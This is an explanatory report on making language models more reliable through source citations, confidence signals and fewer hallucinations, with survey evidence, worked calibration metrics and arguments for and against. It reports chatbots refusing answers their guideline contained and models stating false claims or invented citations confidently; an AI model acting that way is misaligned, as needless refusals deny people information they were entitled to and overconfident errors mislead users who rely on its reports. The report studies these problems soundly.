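# Source citations, confidence signals and fewer hallucinations in language models

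## What users ask for and what the terms mean

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer almost any question fluently, whether or not the answer is true. An invented court case reads just like a real one. Users and researchers have proposed three remedies. A chatbot can cite sources that readers can open and check. It can attach a measure of confidence to its answers, so that readers know which ones to double-check. Or its developers can reduce the number of false statements, partly by training the model to answer "I don't know" more often. The remedies overlap, and people often propose one as a substitute for another.

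About half of US adults used AI chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), although the question's wording changed between the two surveys.

### The evidence of demand

The largest collection of testimony is *What 81,000 people want from AI*, which Anthropic, the company behind Claude, published in March 2026. Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview about their hopes and fears for AI, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. A version of Claude asked a set list of questions and adapted its follow-ups to each reply.

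One interview question was whether AI could develop in ways that went against the person's values or hopes. Claude sorted the replies into categories, and a single interview could count towards several (2.3 on average). Unreliability was the most common concern, at 26.7%, followed by jobs and the economy at 22.3% and the loss of human autonomy at 21.9%. Anthropic describes the unreliability category as covering "hallucinations, inaccuracy, fake citations, verification burden defeating the purpose", so it includes both invented sources and the time people spend checking real ones.

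In a separate count from the same interviews, 37% of people said AI's unreliability gets in the way of good decisions, while 22% said AI helps with them. Anthropic compared five such pairs of benefit and harm, and this was the only one in which more people described the harm than the benefit. Of the people who raised the harm, 79% had experienced it themselves. Nearly half of all lawyers had experienced it, though lawyers also reported the highest rate of real benefit to their decisions.

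These figures need careful interpretation. The respondents were active Claude users who accepted an invitation, and as Anthropic points out, they had already found enough value in AI to keep using it. Claude sorted the responses, although Anthropic says human researchers validated and interpreted the findings throughout. The categories also overlap. One American complained of an assistant that "sounds sure but is often wrong" and so imposes a permanent "fact-check tax". Anthropic displays this remark under misinformation, though it closely fits overconfidence.

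More importantly, the interviews show that unreliability bothers many users, but they contain much less about what users would like developers to do about it. The interviewer asked people what they would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand. Claude sorted the answers into nine categories, from professional excellence to creative expression, none of which concerns accuracy or sources. Worry about jobs also predicted a person's overall attitude to AI better than any other worry did, including worry about unreliability.

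In *Understanding User Experience in Large Language Model Interactions*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) surveyed 411 people, and more than half picked hallucination from a fixed list of things that needed improvement. But the list included neither sources nor confidence signals, and the survey spread mainly through the social media accounts of graduate students and professors.

Two later studies used an open-ended question. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports an online survey of 192 participants, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, conducted in December 2024 and January 2025. Of these, 187 used language models, and about two thirds of the users had encountered hallucinations. Consistent citation of sources was suggested by 20% of participants, and 16% wanted clear warnings about the models' uncertainty. Several wanted a confidence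 score ("Some kind of probability score would be helpful", wrote one). Another 18% proposed training, guidelines or standards for users.

The researchers recruited participants through their own university, LinkedIn and e-mail, and a quarter of the participants were students. The survey also showed them an example of a hallucination, and a few reported losing trust on the spot, so the survey itself may have created some of the demand. The suggestions were ideas for reducing hallucinations, so the people who proposed citations saw them as a fix for invented facts.

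The other study, *Emotional Strain and Frustration in LLM Interactions in Software Engineering* (Martinez Montes and Khojah, 2025), collected answers from 62 software engineers, 35 in industry and 27 in academia. The researchers asked which improvements would make for a better experience, then grouped and counted the free-text answers. "Transparency (source, confidence)" had the most mentions, with 16. Adaptability in communication had 11, better accuracy 6 and fewer hallucinations 4. The engineers wanted transparency because knowing where an answer comes from and how certain it is lets them decide whether to use it, rely on their own judgement or ask a colleague.

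When asked in the same survey what they *expect* of a language model, engineers mentioned accuracy and correctness 39 times and transparency 10 times, so we should not conclude that they care more about sources than about correct answers. Plausibly, they take accuracy for granted as a requirement and name transparency as the thing they are missing. The transparency category also counts sources and confidence together, so we can't tell which of the two the engineers wanted more.

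Patients make similar requests. In *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) offered ten chatbots to people with rheumatic diseases in Germany, and 602 users filled in a questionnaire. Sources and transparency accounted for 17.9% of the free-text comments, behind the quality and depth of the answers (28.6%) and their language and clarity (19.3%). The chatbots already displayed their sources next to each answer, but one commenter still wanted "fuller source details".

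Questions with fixed choices produce much higher figures. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US chatbot users, and 79% rated it important to know when a chatbot is not confident about health advice. The form of the question probably explains much of the gap between that 79% and the one in five who thought of citations unprompted, since it is easy to agree that a feature would be useful. None of these studies made people choose between the three remedies or weigh them against drawbacks such as slower answers or more refusals. The demand therefore looks real and fairly consistent across quite different groups, but its strength is hard to judge.

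### How a model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Developers train the network by having it predict the next fragment across an enormous amount of text. The network learns many facts this way, but it stores them as numerical weights, with no record of which document each fact came from. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 95%, that number measures how likely the word is to come next, which may differ from the chance that the finished sentence is true.

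After this training, a network can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, a second stage in which they adjust the weights further using human ratings of its answers or automatic rewards, such as a point for each correct solution to a mathematics problem. Post-training affects the content and tone of answers, including how certain they sound, and how often the model declines to answer.

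Retrieval supplements the information in a model's weights. Before the model answers, a search program fetches documents from the web or a database and inserts them into the text the model reads. The German chatbots are a typical small example. Each used a single clinical guideline for one disease, which the software had split into passages. When a patient asked a question, the software scored the passages for similarity to it, discarded those below a threshold, and gave up to eight of the rest to the model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model had instructions to keep strictly to that material.

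### Hallucination, sources and abstention

A language model hallucinates when it produces a plausible statement that is false or has no support in its sources. The definition covers both cases because, as *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) notes, researchers usually classify hallucinations by how an output relates either to its source or to knowledge about the world.

The rheumatology chatbots show that checking an answer against the facts and checking it against its source can give opposite results. One chatbot told a patient that no drug in the JAK inhibitor class had specific approval for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. This matched the guideline but was false, because regulators had approved such drugs and the guideline was out of date. Other answers were medically sound but unsupported, because the model drew on its general training instead of the guideline.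 Wilhelmi and colleagues used a second language model to grade all 6,291 answers. It rated 79.1% as fully correct and only 45.0% as fully in line with the retrieved passages. The second figure is rough, since its agreement with a physician's ratings was weak, but the gap is large enough that a report of "fewer hallucinations" is hard to interpret without knowing which measure the researchers used. The rate also depends on whether researchers divide the errors by all questions or only some of them.

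Source attribution means linking a statement in an answer to a document that a reader can open and check. Even when the document exists, the link can fail on citation support or citation faithfulness. Citation support means that the document backs the statement, which a reader can check by reading it. Citation faithfulness means that the model used the document to produce the statement, rather than the link being added afterwards.

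Faithfulness is much harder to judge from outside. The German chatbots matched each sentence to the passages that seemed to support it in a separate step, after the model had finished writing. A citation made this way may support the sentence well, but it is weaker evidence of where the sentence came from, because the model could have written the same sentence without the passage. Support is enough for a patient who wants to know whether a claim is in the guideline, but an engineer trying to find out why a system went wrong also needs faithfulness.

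Abstention means declining to answer. The rheumatology chatbots abstained in 263 of the 6,291 exchanges, or 4.2%. A rheumatologist reviewed these cases and found that the guideline contained the answer in 45 of them. So most of the refusals were appropriate, but about one in six withheld an answer the patient could have been given. A system that declines more often usually makes fewer false statements but also withholds more true ones.

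Whether a model should answer or abstain depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and "I don't know" earns nothing. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points on average, which is above zero only when *p* is above 75%. That figure is the correctness threshold, above which answering scores better on average than abstaining. When errors carry no penalty, the threshold is zero and guessing is always the better policy.

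A model can also ask for missing information. *Wrong with Confidence* tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download, on questions that lacked a necessary piece of information. The models asked for clarification in about a third of the cases. Otherwise they guessed, with lower accuracy and in wording no less certain than usual.

### Confidence and how to score it

Stated confidence is the level of certainty expressed in an answer, either in words ("I'm fairly certain") or as a number ("85%"). An internal confidence signal is information about likely correctness that a developer gets from the model itself. It can come from the probabilities of the words in the answer, from the activations (the numbers passing through the network as it computes) or from how often the answers agree when the same question is asked many times. The two can differ, and users normally see only the stated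 confidence.

Both signals are meant to prevent overreliance, which is accepting a model's answer when it is wrong. A confidence percentage can only help with this if readers know what it refers to, and many do not. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight American chatbot users about what such a percentage meant. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, so she would not need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

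Research on the subject mostly uses the first meaning, the probability that the answer is right. Confidence in this sense has two separate qualities to measure. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the frequency of right answers, so 80% of the answers given 80% confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the actual numbers. The ten invented answers below show how to compute the usual scores. The last column is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

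| Answer | Stated confidence | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| 2 | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| 3 | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| 4 | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| 5 | 90% | wrong | 0.81 |
| 6 | 70% | right | 0.09 |
| 7 | 70% | right | 0.09 |
| 8 | 70% | wrong | 0.49 |
| 9 | 70% | wrong | 0.49 |
| 10 | 50% | wrong | 0.25 |

Six of the ten answers are right, while the average confidence is 78%. Overconfidence means that average confidence is higher than the share of right answers, here by 18 percentage points.

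**Expected calibration error** (ECE) measures the mismatch level by level. One groups the answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (group size ÷ total) × |accuracy − confidence|

Four of the five answers at 90% confidence are right, so accuracy is 80% and the gap is 10 points. Two of the four answers at 70% are right, a gap of 20 points. The single answer at 50% is wrong, a gap of 50 points. The average gap, weighted by each group's share of the answers, is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.18. This equals the overall overconfidence only because the model is overconfident in every group. A model that was overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones could have an average confidence that matched its accuracy and still have a large ECE. With real data,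 researchers have to group nearby values such as 83% and 87%, and the result depends somewhat on where they draw the lines. Small groups are also unreliable, and in the table a group with only one answer contributes 5 of the 18 points.

**The Brier score**, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the average of the last column. The entries add up to 2.26, so the score is 0.226. Zero is perfect, and lower is better. Squaring makes confident mistakes count heavily, and answer 5 alone accounts for more than a third of the total. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination, so it is a useful summary, but a bad score doesn't show which of the two is the problem.

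**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination only. It is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half. The table contains six right answers and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. Each of the four right answers at 90% ties with the one wrong answer at 90% and ranks above the other three, for 3.5 points each. Each of the two right answers at 70% ranks below the wrong answer at 90%, ties with the two at 70% and ranks above the one at 50%, for 2 points each. The total is 18 out of 24, an AUROC of 0.75. A value of 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

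AUROC depends on how the confidence levels rank the answers, not on the size of the numbers. Suppose a developer relabelled the confidence levels in the table to match the observed accuracy, so that 90% became 80%, 70% became 50%, and 50% became 0%. The calibration error would drop to zero and the Brier score would improve to 0.18, but the AUROC would stay at 0.75 because the ranking would not change. Relabelling corrects the confidence levels, provided the correction also holds up on new questions, but it gives the reader no new information about which answer is wrong.

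The opposite extreme is a model that assigns 60% confidence to each of the ten answers. Its ECE is zero because 60% of them are right. Its AUROC is 0.5, and its Brier score is 0.24, slightly worse than the overconfident model's score in the table.

The problem is easier to overlook when the model is good. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence every time and is right on 90 of 100 answers. Its calibration is perfect, and the figure is useful to someone who wants to know how far to trust the model in general. But it doesn't help the user find the ten wrong answers, because it is the same for all 100. If the user has time to check twenty, the confidence figure gives no basis for choosing which ones, and twenty picked at random will contain two of the errors on average.

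A second model might give the same 90 right answers and ten errors, but attach 99% confidence to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one. Its calibration is much worse, with an ECE of 0.104, because none of the answers marked 95% is correct. Its Brier score is almost identical to the first model's, 0.0903 against 0.09. Its AUROC is 1, so a user who learned to recheck everything below 99% would find all ten errors by checking ten answers.

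## The case for sources and confidence signals

Few people expect language models to stop making mistakes soon. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) gives two reasons why a model can't give only true answers: many questions have no certain answer, and a model works from incomplete information that it usually can't check. If some answers will always be wrong, readers need help identifying them.

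### Verifiability

Readers can't tell from a text's fluency whether it is true, so supporters argue that an answer should include a way to check it. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a test called "Attributable to Identified Sources". The system has to supply a passage, P, along with its statement, s. The statement passes if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s".

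In one example, a chatbot tells a user that George Harrison's first solo album was "Wonderwall Music", and then that "he was 25 years old" when it came out. The second statement can't be checked until someone spells out who "he" is and which moment it refers to. It counts as supported by the source passage even though the passage doesn't mention Harrison's age, because the reader can work it out from his date of birth (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968), which the passage does give.

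The test measures only whether the source supports the sentence. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left the quality of the source to other measures, so a sentence that accurately repeats an unreliable website passes.

By 2023 the public was using chatbots that searched the web, and Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) argued in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* that these products should meet the test. They took the word "verifiability" from Wikipedia, whose policy requires sources that fully support each statement, and split the requirement into two measures. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. A chatbot that cited every page on the internet after each sentence would have high recall and very low precision.

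Liu and colleagues wanted a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because readers differ in what they find obvious. They exempted only remarks about the system itself and questions to the user.

They then audited four search chatbots. People found the answers fluent and useful, but the citations fully supported only about half the sentences. The answers that seemed most helpful also tended to have the least accurate citations. The researchers suspected that systems which copied closely from web pages got their citations right but included material that didn't answer the question. Four products from early 2023 can't establish a general rule, but in this sample, how helpful an answer seemed was a misleading guide to the accuracy of its citations.

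The idea has since grown into a research field. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers by Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, found 28 papers from 2023 on generating text with supporting evidence, and 96 from 2024. Most of the surveyed papers put citations directly after each claim, which lets readers check claims one at a time. But 43% of the papers cite whole documents and only 12% cite single sentences. Readers can check a claim against a forty-page report, but they first have to find the right paragraph.

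The premise about fluency seems hard to dispute. The argument is weaker on the work of checking sources. If every sentence has a source, a careful reader has a lot to open and read, and most people won't do it.

### Selective checking

Nobody has time to check every answer, so supporters of confidence signals argue for a signal that ranks answers by their risk of being wrong. People could then check the riskiest answers first and find more errors in the time they have.

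As in the earlier example, a reader has 100 answers, ten of them wrong. Suppose that checking an answer always reveals whether it is right, and that the reader checks the twenty answers a confidence signal flags as doubtful. The figures below are invented, and the result for random checking is an average.

| What the reader does | Answers checked | Errors found | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
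| Checks everything | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Has no signal and checks 20 at random | 20 | 2 | 8 |
| Follows a flag that discriminates well | 20 | 9 | 1 |
| Follows a flag that discriminates moderately | 20 | 6 | 4 |
| Follows a flag that does not discriminate | 20 | 2 | 8 |

With the good flag, the reader checks a fifth of the answers and misses one error. The error rate among the 80 unchecked answers falls from 10% to just over 1%. With the useless flag, eight of the 80 unchecked answers are wrong, so the rate stays at 10%. A reader who assumes that unflagged answers are safer is worse off than someone with no signal.

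The flags in the table have AUROCs of 0.89, 0.72 and 0.5. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviews published results on realistic factual questions and finds that most AUROCs fall between 0.70 and 0.85. A simple flag in that range would catch roughly six to eight of the ten errors. A graded score with the same AUROC could catch fewer among its twenty lowest-ranked answers, because AUROC averages over every possible cut-off. Checking the answers picked out by either kind of signal would still find several times as many errors as checking the same number at random. The argument therefore depends on a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones, even imperfectly, and on a reader who acts on it.

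A developer could use the same signal to withhold doubtful answers instead of flagging them. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its error rate to 5% meant withholding 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%. It fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more, which they say no current method reaches on questions that depend on factual knowledge. They prefer flagging doubtful answers to withholding them, mainly because flagging keeps all the right answers available.

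### Honesty

Honesty would be a reason to use confidence signals even if they saved no labour. A speaker who has reason to doubt a statement but makes it flatly leaves the listener to face the consequences if it is wrong. The listener might have checked, asked someone else or waited if the speaker had expressed doubt.

Yona and colleagues call expressing uncertainty "a form of honesty" and compare it with medicine. Patients trust a good doctor, who cannot know everything, because the doctor distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis. Yona and colleagues would also restrict the word "hallucination" to confident errors, so a suitably hedged false answer would not count. That is narrower than the usual definition, and a developer who adopted it could report fewer hallucinations without correcting any false answers.

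Yona and colleagues define a language model as uncertain to the extent that it would give conflicting answers if asked the same question repeatedly. This definition applies even if a model has no doubts in the human sense. A model that gives six different dates in ten attempts misrepresents its uncertainty if it states one of them flatly. If it gives the same wrong date all ten times, confident wording is honest but mistaken, and only better knowledge will fix the error. Adding "I might be wrong" to every answer isn't honest in this sense either, because the phrase then doesn't reflect how uncertain the model is about each one.

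This makes the honesty argument easier to defend but weaker than a reader might assume. A model can be honest in this sense and still give a false answer, because it only has to indicate accurately how settled that answer is.

The main developers have already accepted the principle in writing. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, includes a rule of thumb that a model should express uncertainty whenever it would, or should, change what the user does. The model should be more explicit as the doubt and the stakes increase. False precision also breaks the rule. For example, a model asked how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age should give a rough figure such as "100-150" and not "127".

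OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes. From best to worst, they are a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't settle when a model should hedge, because that depends on how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose we score them 4, 3, 0, −3 and −12, and let *p* be the chance that the answer is right:

- A confident answer earns 4*p* − 12(1 − *p*) points on average.
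- A hedged answer earns 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*).
- No answer earns 0.

On average, a hedged answer scores higher than no answer when *p* is above 50%, and a confident answer scores higher than a hedged one when *p* is above 90%. Without the option to hedge, the model should answer only when *p* is above 75%, as in the earlier example. Hedging therefore lets it offer answers between 50% and 75% that it would otherwise withhold, and attach a warning to those between 75% and 90%. Different scores would move these thresholds, and if hedging a right answer lost too many points, the range where hedging is the best option would shrink or disappear.

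By default, OpenAI wants models to express doubt in ordinary language ("I think", "I'm not sure") and to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. This suits conversation, but a few stock phrases can't rank 100 answers very finely, so a model could follow the norm perfectly and still be of limited use for deciding which answers to check. OpenAI revised the Model Spec again in August 2026, adding a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes*.

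Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and conduct the company wants from Claude, lists calibration as part of honesty. Claude should avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has", so excessive hedging also breaks the norm. Anthropic calls deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy or placate someone, "epistemic cowardice". It also argues that honesty matters more for Claude than for an individual person because Claude talks to very many people, and a small dishonesty that seems harmless in one conversation could damage trust in all the others.

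These documents describe the companies' aims. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering the whole Model Spec, using another model to grade the responses. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%, so publishing a norm doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. The overall scores also cover matters such as tone and safety, so they don't measure how often the models expressed doubt when they should have.

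### Calibration as a main training target

In November 2026, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, made a much broader argument. They claim that many apparently unrelated failures are forms of miscalibration, and that developers should therefore make calibration a primary target of both testing and training. They distinguish four forms:

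| Form | Example | What should match |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | Asked for a random number from 1 to 10, a model picks 7 over 60% of the time | The model's picks and the distribution the user asked for |
| Semantic | A model confidently states that "strawberry" contains two Rs | Confidence in a claim and whether the claim is correct |
| Distributional | A model fills a story about a Black protagonist with a few stereotyped slang words | The range of outputs and the range of valid ones |
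| Metacognitive | A model writes a thousand word fragments of reasoning before adding 2 and 3 | The model's estimate of its own ability and its actual success |

For each case, Hu and colleagues ask what distribution the model produces and what distribution it should match. They regard separate fixes as "patches, not cures". Retrieval, for example, supplies missing facts but doesn't make the model better at recognizing which questions it can answer correctly. A developer could instead send each question to a specialized model, but the program that chooses between the models would need accurate estimates of each model's abilities.

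The GPT-4 report included calibration curves, which plot confidence against accuracy. Hu and colleagues found no calibration metrics in any of the main developers' later reports, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6.

The semantic form is calibration in the ordinary sense, and the random-number case is a reasonable extension of the term, since one can count the picks and compare them with the requested odds. Applying the term to the distributional form is more doubtful. One can count how often 80% forecasts come true, but no comparable count determines how much slang a story should contain. Someone has to choose the reference distribution, partly on the basis of values. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measurement depends on this choice, but calling the result "miscalibration" makes it sound more objective than it is.

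The metacognitive form mixes beliefs with decisions. A model might accurately estimate its chances of getting 2 + 3 right and still write a thousand fragments, because nothing in its training penalised length. Hu and colleagues themselves describe a medical model that expresses low confidence in a diagnosis but answers anyway because it favours responsiveness, a problem that better confidence estimates wouldn't fix.

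Hu and colleagues describe the framework as "diagnostic rather than causal", yet their case against patches depends on a shared "root" that developers should target. If the framework only classifies failures, it gives no reason to expect that training for one form of calibration will improve the others. Their evidence that bigger models don't solve the problem has a similar weakness, because it comes from a study by Cao, Valiant and Liang of how errors build up as models generate text, not whether stated confidence matches correct answers.

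These objections leave standing a narrower proposal that developers should publish how well a model's confidence tracks correctness, and train models to improve it. Even then, Yona and colleagues recommend putting discrimination ahead of calibration, since a model that gives every answer the same confidence can be perfectly calibrated. Hu and colleagues offer a useful reply to people who dislike hedged answers. They note that a system doesn't have to display a reliable confidence signal, and can instead use it internally to decide when to search, ask a question or hand over to a person.

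### Why supporters want both

Readers can use confidence signals to decide which claims to check, then check them against the cited sources. Yona and colleagues also connect the two, saying that a model's expression of doubt invites the user to verify the answer or seek out more sources.

Sources make each check faster, and confidence signals reduce the number of checks. Suppose that checking an answer from scratch takes ten minutes, while reading a cited passage takes two. Checking 100 answers without either feature takes 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. With sources alone, it takes 200 minutes. With the good flag from the earlier example and no sources, checking the twenty flagged answers also takes 200 minutes. With both, checking takes 40 minutes but misses one error.

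The calculation assumes that reading the source settles the question, but sometimes it doesn't. When the rheumatology chatbot repeated a false statement about JAK inhibitors from its outdated guideline, a patient who opened the guideline would have seen the statement confirmed. A confidence signal could help there only if it estimated whether the answer was true, not just whether it matched the guideline.

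## The case against, and the view that errors should be cut first

Critics of citations worry less about patients who open an outdated guideline than about those who see a link, take it as proof and read no further. Other critics doubt that a model's statement of confidence means anything, or that users and companies would accept the drawbacks of producing one. Others would rather developers focused on making models right more often.

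### Citations and false authority

A citation lets readers check a claim, but it can also raise their trust before they have checked anything. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) explains this with two older ideas. The philosopher Annette Baier's work suggests that trusting people means monitoring them less, as when a customer leaves a car with a mechanic. "Social proof" is the tendency to take other people's endorsement as a sign that something is sound. A citation looks like an outside endorsement, and it also gives readers a way to monitor the chatbot, which can reassure even those who never use it.

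*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Warren and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of Microsoft's Copilot trusted links on matters of fact, whichever website they led to. One participant said a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". The participants came from a university, where people tend to assume that a citation supports the sentence it follows, so other users may be warier. But Li and Aral found a similar effect in a much larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), which showed search results to 4,927 US adults. Adding links raised trust in the AI results, and invented or broken links raised it as much as valid ones.

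On this view, an invented source is worse than no source, because it makes readers less doubtful of a claim without giving them a good reason to be.

However, trusting an unopened citation isn't always a mistake. Experts do it too. *GhostCite* (2026) reports a survey in which 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly. This habit works tolerably well when nearly all references are sound, but otherwise it lets invented ones through. So how strong the objection is depends on how often chatbots' citations support their claims.

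Citations also make checking possible for the minority who do it. Liu and colleagues could audit the citations of four search chatbots only because the answers came with links. Ding and colleagues gave some participants citations taken at random from other people's questions. When participants hovered over such a citation to see its web address, they trusted the answer no more than answers without citations. This suggests that a bad citation no longer raises trust once someone looks at it. However, the comparison rests on few cases, because participants looked at the citations for fewer than one in ten of the answers that had them, and those who looked may have been more suspicious to begin with.

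Some readers don't check the cited sources. Chatbots could show the supporting passage beside the claim, which the people Warren and colleagues interviewed tended to prefer because it makes checking quicker.

### Confidence as generated text

A model that states 85% confidence produces that number the way it produces the rest of its answer, by predicting likely text. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) argue in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that such a model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often those people are right. Calibration then has to come from outside the model. A developer can relabel the confidence levels, as in the earlier example, or use a statistical procedure that returns a set of answers large enough to include the right one at a chosen rate. Vandeventer and colleagues add that, by default, a model trained to continue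 text doesn't decline to continue.

All three work for Duo Dimensio, a company that builds a rival kind of model trained on numerical records, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. But others share their suspicion. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes results suggesting that models' confidence scores imitate the language of their training data. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small chat models report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when they are simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right.

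A confidence statement may still carry information even though it is generated text. An answer about a capital city is also generated text, from a model that learned how people write about capitals, and it usually names the right one. Researchers can test whether confidence statements are informative by collecting many of them and measuring how well they predict correctness. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) takes this approach and treats the stated score as "one noisy observation". Vandeventer and colleagues themselves describe stated confidence as "imperfectly coupled to correctness", which is weaker than saying the two are unrelated.

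*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence about where a model's stated confidence comes from. The researchers studied Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model made by their employer, Google DeepMind. The model answered trivia questions and rated its confidence in each answer. The researchers copied the activations from the line break just after a low-confidence answer and inserted them at the same point after a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The reverse swap raised it, and swaps between two answers with similar confidence had no comparable effect.

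The activations also explained a substantial part of the variation in stated confidence that word probabilities left unexplained. So the model assesses the particular answer before it writes its confidence, and the number partly reflects that assessment. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well (AUROC 0.71). Most of these experiments used very short answers and prevented the model from reasoning in writing first, so the results may not hold for long explanations.

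The objection still partly holds for unfamiliar questions. Vandeventer and colleagues cite evidence that a model's self-assessment can be informative on familiar kinds of questions and less so on new ones. A correction that works on trivia may therefore fail on tax law, and a user can't tell from the confidence score whether it has failed.

### What a single number means

Even an informative number can be ambiguous when an answer contains several claims. Suppose an answer about a medicine makes ten claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being true, and the model took all ten from the same leaflet. A chatbot could honestly display any of three figures:

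| What the number measures | Figure |
|---|---|
| Chance that all ten claims are true | 0.9¹⁰, or about 35% |
| Share of the claims expected to be true | 90% |
| Share of the claims that match the leaflet | 100% |

The gap between the first two readings grows as an answer gets longer. With thirty such claims, the chance that all are true drops to about 4%, while the expected share of true claims stays at 90%. The eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed interpreted the percentage in roughly all three ways among them. Researchers also have to choose how to count errors in an answer with several claims. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, allows an answer with even one falsehood to count as an error, but says that degrees of hallucination would be more natural for long answers.

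A chatbot could explain on screen which figure it is showing. That would remove the ambiguity, but a reader still wouldn't know which of the ten claims to doubt.

*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives each claim in an answer its own confidence score. One model splits the answer into claims of at most 15 words. The system scores each claim by asking a model to assess it, by counting how often it recurs in repeated answers, or by combining the two. It then adjusts the scores using questions with known answers.

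With GPT-4o on trivia questions, the method had an expected calibration error of 0.006, compared with 0.096 for a standard correction applied to whole answers. On questions built around common misconceptions, its error was 0.412, against 0.118 for the standard correction. GPT-4o stated the misconceptions confidently, and the claim scores reproduced that confidence. Even on the trivia, the method was better calibrated but worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.62 against 0.77. Trivia is also an odd test for a method meant mainly for long answers.

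*DECK* (2026) identifies two unsolved problems with scoring claims in long answers. When a model answers the same question several times, it paraphrases and reorders the content, which makes it hard to match a claim across answers. The same claim can also be worded in different ways, each with a different probability. Scoring every claim also gives the reader more to take in, since an answer with ten claims would come with ten scores. One of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed proposed highlighting only the doubtful parts and asking the reader to fact-check them.

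### Wei Xing's commercial objection

Kalai and colleagues proposed that developers change the scoring of standard tests so that models no longer gain by guessing. Later that month, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield responded in The Conversation with *Why OpenAI's Solution to AI Hallucinations Would Kill ChatGPT Tomorrow* (2025). He accepted that the proposal would reduce hallucinations but argued that it wouldn't survive in a consumer product.

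Xing's first reason is that people are used to getting a confident answer to almost any question. He expected many users to leave if ChatGPT said "I don't know" to even 30% of queries. He had seen a similar reaction in an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertain measurements than with displays that showed confident ones, even when the confident readings later proved inaccurate.

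His second reason is the cost of computing. To estimate its uncertainty, a model has to consider several possible answers, which becomes expensive across millions of queries a day. Asking users clarifying questions would add to the cost. Cheaper chips would reduce it, but estimating uncertainty would still cost more than guessing.

Xing made an exception for high-stakes uses. In medical diagnosis, financial trading or supply chains, a hallucination can cost far more than the extra computing, so the proposal is affordable and even necessary. But consumer products dominate AI development, so he concluded that hallucinations would persist until business incentives changed.

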